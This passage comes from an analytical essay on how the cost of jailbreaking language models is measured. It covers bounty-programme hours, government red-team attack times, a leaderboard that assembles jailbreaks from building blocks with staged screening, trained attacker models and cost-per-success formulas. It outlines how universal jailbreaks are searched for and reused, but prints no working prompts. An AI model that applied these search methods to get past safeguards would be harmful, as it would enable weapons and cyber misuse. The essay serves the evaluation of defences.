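The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than 1,736 hours of attacks might suggest. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the same rate as with the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. For jailbreaks that get answers to six or more questions, the expected number at the older rate is 3.7, and the chance of seeing at most one is about 12%. However, the table may understate the improvement, because participants who attacked the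 last two systems received sample questions with the grading criteria, and the top reward rose to $35,000. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper. Compared with the rebuilt older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less.

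Still, 0.05% is only one request in 2,000. If a provider closed accounts after five blocked requests, as in the earlier example, an ordinary user would now reach the limit after at least 10,000 requests instead of about 500. A working chemist would presumably reach it much sooner than most people, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### What the hours measure

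People who found universal jailbreaks for the older design reported an average of 27 hours' work, and an attacker who already knows a talented jailbreaker should expect something close to that. Most participants found none, so an attacker who can't tell in advance who will succeed also has to count the hours of those who fail. The final system received about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the 695,000 attempts on the older design would have taken about 6,100 hours, or 1,500 for each universal jailbreak, which is closer to what an attacker who recruits strangers should expect.

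The hours are also rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues derived them from usage logs, which can miss work done away from the system, and adjusted them using participants' own reports. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The private programme paid only about $20 per estimated hour, and it paid in full for answers with half the detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with greater incentives.

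Prior knowledge can make an even bigger difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert at the institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. The institute fairly presents this roughly 40-fold increase as a sign of better safeguards, but the first figure measures the time to apply a publicly known attack, while the second includes the time to develop a new one.

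Xander Davies of the same institute uses attack times throughout his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), but calls them a "pretty rough metric". He adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. An hour of expert work in 2026 may therefore accomplish more than an hour in 2024, so a system whose attack time stays the same may have improved.

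Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search. A jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find works out to two hours of searching per question if only its finder uses it, for 50 questions, but about seven seconds if 1,000 people each use it for 50 questions. Hours to discovery therefore measure only F, the one-time effort of finding the jailbreak.

### Differences between subjects and developers

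Protection against universal jailbreaks in one subject may not extend to others. On one model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more robust. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

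*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness in July 2026. At FAR.AI, they assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested them in five areas of weapons and cyber misuse. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, a looser standard than Anthropic's eight out of eight. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

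| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns show how much skill matters even when everyone starts from the same material. The experts' combinations were universal 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Expertise made no difference on the other two models, which had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Their predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also had none.

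A newer model can be safer in one area without being safer in others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

The strongest models may still have universal jailbreaks, even though none turned up in the sample. A thousand failures in a thousand random tries are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could be universal. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers, whereas people in the bounty programmes could spend hours adjusting a single jailbreak this way.

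## The price of a universal jailbreak in 2026, and what cost figures count

Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. Their random search cost an average of $58 in model fees per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which they give a lower bound of about $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread in cost as more than a hundredfold.

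In the cost model, these prices are estimates of F, the one-time cost. Other cost figures from 2026 treat reuse differently, so comparing them requires knowing what each one counts.

### How the leaderboard test works

The 67 building blocks consist of 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and 44 additions, such as disguises and follow-up messages. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

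The requests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each of these five areas. Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the team screened the combinations in three stages:

1. Every combination faced eight requests from each area and advanced in the areas where it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests from the same area and had to work on at least half.
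3. The rest faced all 72 requests from the area and counted as universal if they worked on 75% of them, or 54.

The first stage takes only 60,000 trials per model and loses few good candidates. A combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, compared with 11% for one that works 25% of the time.

The $58 and $278 are the total spending on the random search divided by the number of finds. With 63 finds on Grok and 18 on Gemini, the team must have spent about $3,700 on Grok ($3.65 per candidate) and $5,000 on Gemini ($5 per candidate). Since the team tested every candidate on at least 40 requests, the average request cost at most 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

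An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at random, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The true prices are therefore probably lower than those reported.

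The problem is worst in biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes. If those misses were random, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would pass the final stage less than one time in ten. They can't be entirely random, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. The estimate of the miss rate also rests on only 60 answers. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four newest models, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini, the judges' misses may be part of the reason.

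### The price formula

Timm and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the simple average. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the finds may be minor variants of one idea. They therefore also calculate the expected cost for an attacker who tries candidates in random order, tests each on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on many more and stops at the first that proves universal. With simplified symbols, the formula is

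c × [K₁ + p(K₂ − K₁)] × V/W × D,

where

- c is the average price of trying a candidate on one request;
- K₁ is the number of requests in the quick screen (8), K₂ is the number in the full test (103), and p is the share of candidates that pass the screen;
- V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V/W is how many the attacker has to try;
- D is a penalty for near-duplicates, which is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and higher if they overlap.

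A test with 103 requests is large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, at conventional error rates.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, D is 2, and of 1,000 candidates, 7% pass the screen and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker then uses 8 + 0.07 × 95 = 14.65 requests per candidate and tries 50 candidates, for about $37, or $73 with the penalty. Without the screen, each candidate takes 103 requests and the price with the penalty rises to $515.

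The table gives the team's estimates for the two models that broke.

| Area | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
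| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The absolute prices depend heavily on the attacker's screening method. When the team varied the screening, the median price across the five areas ranged from $120 to $925 on Grok and from $285 to $3,300 on Gemini. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every setting, followed by Gemini.

The penalty D is hard to justify as a search cost. The team calculates it by measuring how many building blocks the successful candidates share. Ten equally good candidates with nothing in common give D = 1, while ten made from the same blocks give D = 10, which multiplies the price by ten. But if ten candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who draws at random needs about 91 tries on average to find the first, however similar the ten are. Similarity matters later, when the provider responds, because a filter trained on one jailbreak will probably stop its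 near-copies too. D is therefore a better indicator of how long jailbreaks will keep working than of what the first one costs to find.

### The bound for models that did not break

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace that price with a limit based on the statistical "rule of three". If a share r of all candidates is universal, the chance of finding none among 1,000 is about e^(−1000r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 1,000. They therefore set W to 3, or one find per 333 candidates, approximately.

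This bound depends on the tester's budget as well as the model. If the team had tried 10,000 candidates and again found nothing, the bound for the same model would have been ten times as high. The bound also applies to the average price, and some attackers would pay much less. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the expected price.

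The $14,200 figure also looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates. It doesn't change when screening is used, even though screening makes Grok about five to seven times cheaper to break, so it apparently includes the cost of fully testing nearly every candidate. Almost all candidates presumably fail the screen on Claude and GPT, so an attacker could discard them after eight requests instead of 103. Trying 333 candidates would then cost about $1,100 by the team's formula. That is five to eleven times the price of a jailbreak for Grok in the areas where it broke, rather than a hundred times. The true gap may be far larger, since nobody knows how much more searching it would take to break the two stronger models this way.

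### What the $58 leaves out

The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect and adapt the building blocks, write test requests and build reliable judges. They would do this work once and could then reuse it against every model, much like the precomputation in Logjam. The team used the same toolkit on seven models. If building it had cost $20,000 in labour (an invented figure), each model's share would be about $2,900, far more than the $58 for the search. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that, for an attacker without such tools, their figures show only how the models compare.

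The $58 figure also doesn't account for skill, since it comes from the random search. Of the combinations the red-teamer chose, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so the red-teamer would have needed only one or two tries on average. Testing one candidate on 103 requests would cost at most about $9 on Grok. The rest of the price is the expert's time, which Davies includes by measuring in red-team hours.

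Most importantly, the test covers only static attacks, which don't adapt to the target's answers. Adaptive searches would have been too expensive to run for so many combinations, but the team describes them as particularly effective against the most robust models. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one. The $14,200 is therefore a bound on one kind of search and doesn't show that a capable attacker would have to spend that much.

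### Measures that start afresh with every request

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a cost per success to evaluate a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. The defence trains a model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers. For each attack, they divide the average effort per request, b, by the success rate s. They then compare the result with the same figure for the undefended model:

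(b/s with the defence) ÷ (b/s without it).

A result of 5 means each success takes five times as much effort. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the results for seven attacks ranged from 3.1 to 122.

Dividing by the success rate matters because the average number of attempts alone can understate a defence's effect. In another test, the team allowed an automated attack up to ten attempts per request. The defence raised the average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0, a factor of 2.3, but it also cut the share of requests on which the attack succeeded from 90.8% to 38.3%. The number of attempts per success therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 4 to 21.

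The largest result, 122, is very uncertain because it comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). One success would have given roughly 244, and four about 61. The team also counts messages for some attacks and attempts or rounds of revision for others, so a result of 12 for one attack and 6 for another doesn't mean that the first costs the attacker twice as much.

A defence can also raise the attacker's cost by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. One version of the model cut one attack's success rate to 0.8% but refused 36.7% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. For the final version, the figures were 20.8% and 7.0%.

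Miah and colleagues note that their cost per success doesn't depend on how many requests they test. Each request gets its own search, so total effort and total successes grow together. If an attacker could find one jailbreak and use it on all 120 requests, the average cost per success would fall as the number of requests rose. Their measure doesn't account for this saving, which is reasonable for the attacks they tested but would greatly overstate the running cost of a universal jailbreak.

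*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the attacker's computation, which, unlike counts of messages or attempts, can be used to compare attacks that work in different ways. But computation is a poor measure of handwritten jailbreaks, which mostly take a person's time. The total computation used to find an attack still has to be divided by the number of uses to get a figure per use.

### Leaving out the one-time cost

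Zhe and colleagues, whose suffixes work across families of merged models, report the average time to compute one prompt, excluding all one-time preparation and training.

The search needs several fine-tuned models. The main experiments used three, and training each took about 45 minutes on eight processors for a model with 7 billion weights. That adds up to about 18 processor-hours before the attacker computes any suffixes. Spread over the 100 requests in the timing test, this is about 11 processor-minutes per request, but an attacker with only one request needs the full 18 hours. An attacker who can download suitable models doesn't need to do this training, so a cost estimate should leave it out only for such attackers.

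The time per prompt also overstates the computing time needed to attack each product. The attacker computes a separate suffix for each request, but can try that suffix on every merged model with the same base. If it works on 50 products, the computing time per product is a fiftieth of the reported figure.

Counting computation helps make comparisons between attacks fair. In the main results on Llama-2-7B, the new attack succeeded 65.8% of the time and plain GCG 20.7%, but the new attack had better surrogates. When the team gave older attacks the same kind of surrogates and the same number of model evaluations, the best of them reached 41.6%. Across the three model families in this comparison, the new attack led the best older one by 16 to 38 percentage points.

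### Training an attacker once

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) comes closer to counting reuse. It presents Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains a language model to write jailbreaks. Training is a one-time cost, since the trained model can then be used against new requests and new targets.

The researchers trained one attacker for each target on 60 harmful requests and tested it on 40 others. The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of 512 attempts succeeded. A detector is a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Circuit Breakers is an added defence that changes the target model itself.

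| Target | IHO, 60 training requests | IHO, 40 new requests | Best other attack, 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 97 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73 | 80 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 62 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers and detector | 35 | 57 | 20 |

IHO did better on the new requests than on the 60 it had trained on, partly because the new requests were somewhat easier. On two other defended versions of Llama-3, it did slightly worse on the new requests. It clearly hadn't just memorized attacks for the training requests.

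The paper divides the computation used for training by the 60 training requests. This is fairer than counting all of that computation or none of it, but the number 60 is specific to the experiment. An attacker who uses the trained model on 6,000 requests needs a hundredth as much training computation per request, and one who uses it on a single request needs 60 times as much.

A trained attacker can be reused, but it still needs many queries to find a prompt for each new request. On Qwen2.5-7B, IHO came close to its highest success rate after about 100 attempts. At 5 cents each, those attempts would cost up to $5 per request, whereas a universal jailbreak with a 75% success rate needs only one or two queries. The extra queries keep m high and make the attack easier to notice. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for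 this kind of testing.

Attacks transferred best between models that were about equally robust. Attackers trained on weak models did badly against strong ones, and those trained on strong models also lost some of their success against weak ones. This qualifies the suggestion from Ball and colleagues' small experiment that a resistant surrogate may be worth the extra effort.

The most striking transfer was to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that its provider runs behind a filter. With up to 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 85% for one trained on GLM itself and 27.5% for the better of two older attacks. If the test used the same 40 new requests, as seems likely from the percentages, the two trained attackers differ by only three requests. But the attacker trained on Qwen achieved this without querying GLM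 during training.

These percentages rely on an automated judge. In a human check, the researchers found that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, reporting more than three times the true rate. IHO remained well ahead of the other attacks after correction, though one team member did all the labelling. An overstated success rate makes the cost per success look too low, which is the opposite of the error in FAR.AI's test.

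### Five prices for one attack

Suppose again that a universal jailbreak costs $300 to find and 5 cents to use, that it works three times in four, and that an attacker uses it 10,000 times. The table shows the figure each way of counting gives for this attack.

| What the figure counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The search for one universal jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues count it | $300 |
| A new search for every request, divided by the success rate, as in Miah and colleagues | $400 |
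| The one-time cost divided by 60 training requests, as for IHO | $5 |
| Each further prompt without the one-time cost, as in Zhe and colleagues | $0.05 |
| All spending divided by all successes | $0.11 |

The highest figure is 8,000 times the lowest, although the attack is the same. Only the last row is based on the actual number of uses, which no tester can know in advance.

### The jailbreak tax

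An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss of quality *The Jailbreak Tax*. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so their prices don't account for lost accuracy.

Let q be the share of an unguarded model's performance that survives the jailbreak. The average cost of a correct answer is then roughly

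(F/n + m)/(sq).

A loss of 35% multiplies the cost by about 1.5, and a loss of 10% by 1.1. Reuse spreads F over more answers but leaves q unchanged, so the tax applies to every answer, including those from a jailbreak copied for free. The formula also understates the harm to an attacker who can't recognize a wrong answer, because the time and materials spent following it may cost far more than the query.

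Timm and colleagues write that the tax disappears as models become more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the study they cite, supports a somewhat weaker claim: the more capable model lost less capability than the smaller one, but sometimes still lost some. The loss also varies between jailbreaks, as with the two disguises Cunningham and colleagues described. Providers therefore can't count on poor answers to protect their best models, and an attacker who plans to ask many questions has reason to look for a jailbreak that degrades the answers less.

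Automated judges may also accept answers that are too vague to use. When Zhe and colleagues had people read 50 answers that their judge had counted as successes, 34 contained specific, usable content and 16 were vague or incomplete. If the same proportion held for all their results on Llama-2-7B, the success rate would fall from 65.8% to about 45%, and a usable answer would cost nearly one and a half times as much as a counted success.

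### When a cost per success is useful

A cost per query or per success is most useful for ranking defences. If a tester runs the same attack in the same way on two systems, many errors in the absolute price affect both. FAR.AI's ranking held under every change the team made to its assumptions. The expert's combinations also did best on the same models and areas as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-area pairs. A cheap random search can therefore find the weak points that a skilled attacker would exploit, at least on models as weak as Grok and Gemini.

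Even a ranking can mislead if the tester doesn't let the attacker adapt. When Zhe and colleagues trained merged models to refuse 1,000 of their own attack prompts, the attack's success rate fell from between 66% and 78% to between 16% and 21%, so each success takes about four times as many attempts. But that increase assumes the attacker keeps using the attack that the defence was trained against. Rerunning the search on the retrained model might reduce the number of attempts again.

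Cost per success is also the right measure for attacks that have to start again for each request, for example with a new conversation or a newly optimized image. These attacks have no one-time cost to spread across requests, so the total cost is the number of successes multiplied by the average cost per success. The number of queries also matters because each query gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker. An attack that needs 100 queries per request may be affordable at 5 cents a query but still impractical against a provider that closes accounts.

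The measure fails when people share a finished attack. The next table uses FAR.AI's figures as reported, with $58 for Grok and a bound of $14,200 for the two strongest models. It assumes that a query costs 9 cents on each model and that the jailbreak works three times in four.

| Total uses by everyone | Cost per success, $58 search | Cost per success, $14,200 search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.99 | $947 | 237 |
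| 1,000 | $0.20 | $19.05 | 97 |
| 100,000 | $0.12 | $0.31 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.12 | $0.14 | 1.2 |

If enough people share a jailbreak, a model that was more than 200 times as expensive to break as another costs almost the same to misuse, because the people who copy the jailbreak pay only 12 cents for either model.

Reuse can reverse the ranking of two defences. For example, one defence might make a jailbreak cost $14,000 to find but let it work 75% of the time afterwards, while another might let attackers find a jailbreak for $60 but stop it on 95% of attempts. At 5 cents a query, 1,000 successes cost about $14 each against the first defence and $1.06 each against the second, so the first looks much stronger. At 100,000 successes, the first costs attackers 21 cents per success and the second $1. The order changes at around 15,000 successes. A tester who publishes only one average cost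 per success has implicitly chosen a number of uses, and that choice determines which defence ranks higher.

The number of times an attacker can use a jailbreak depends largely on the provider. If the provider blocks it after 20 uses, almost all the difference in search costs remains, as the first row of the table shows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A provider that made reporting easier could block shared jailbreaks sooner, raising their cost per success without making them harder to find.
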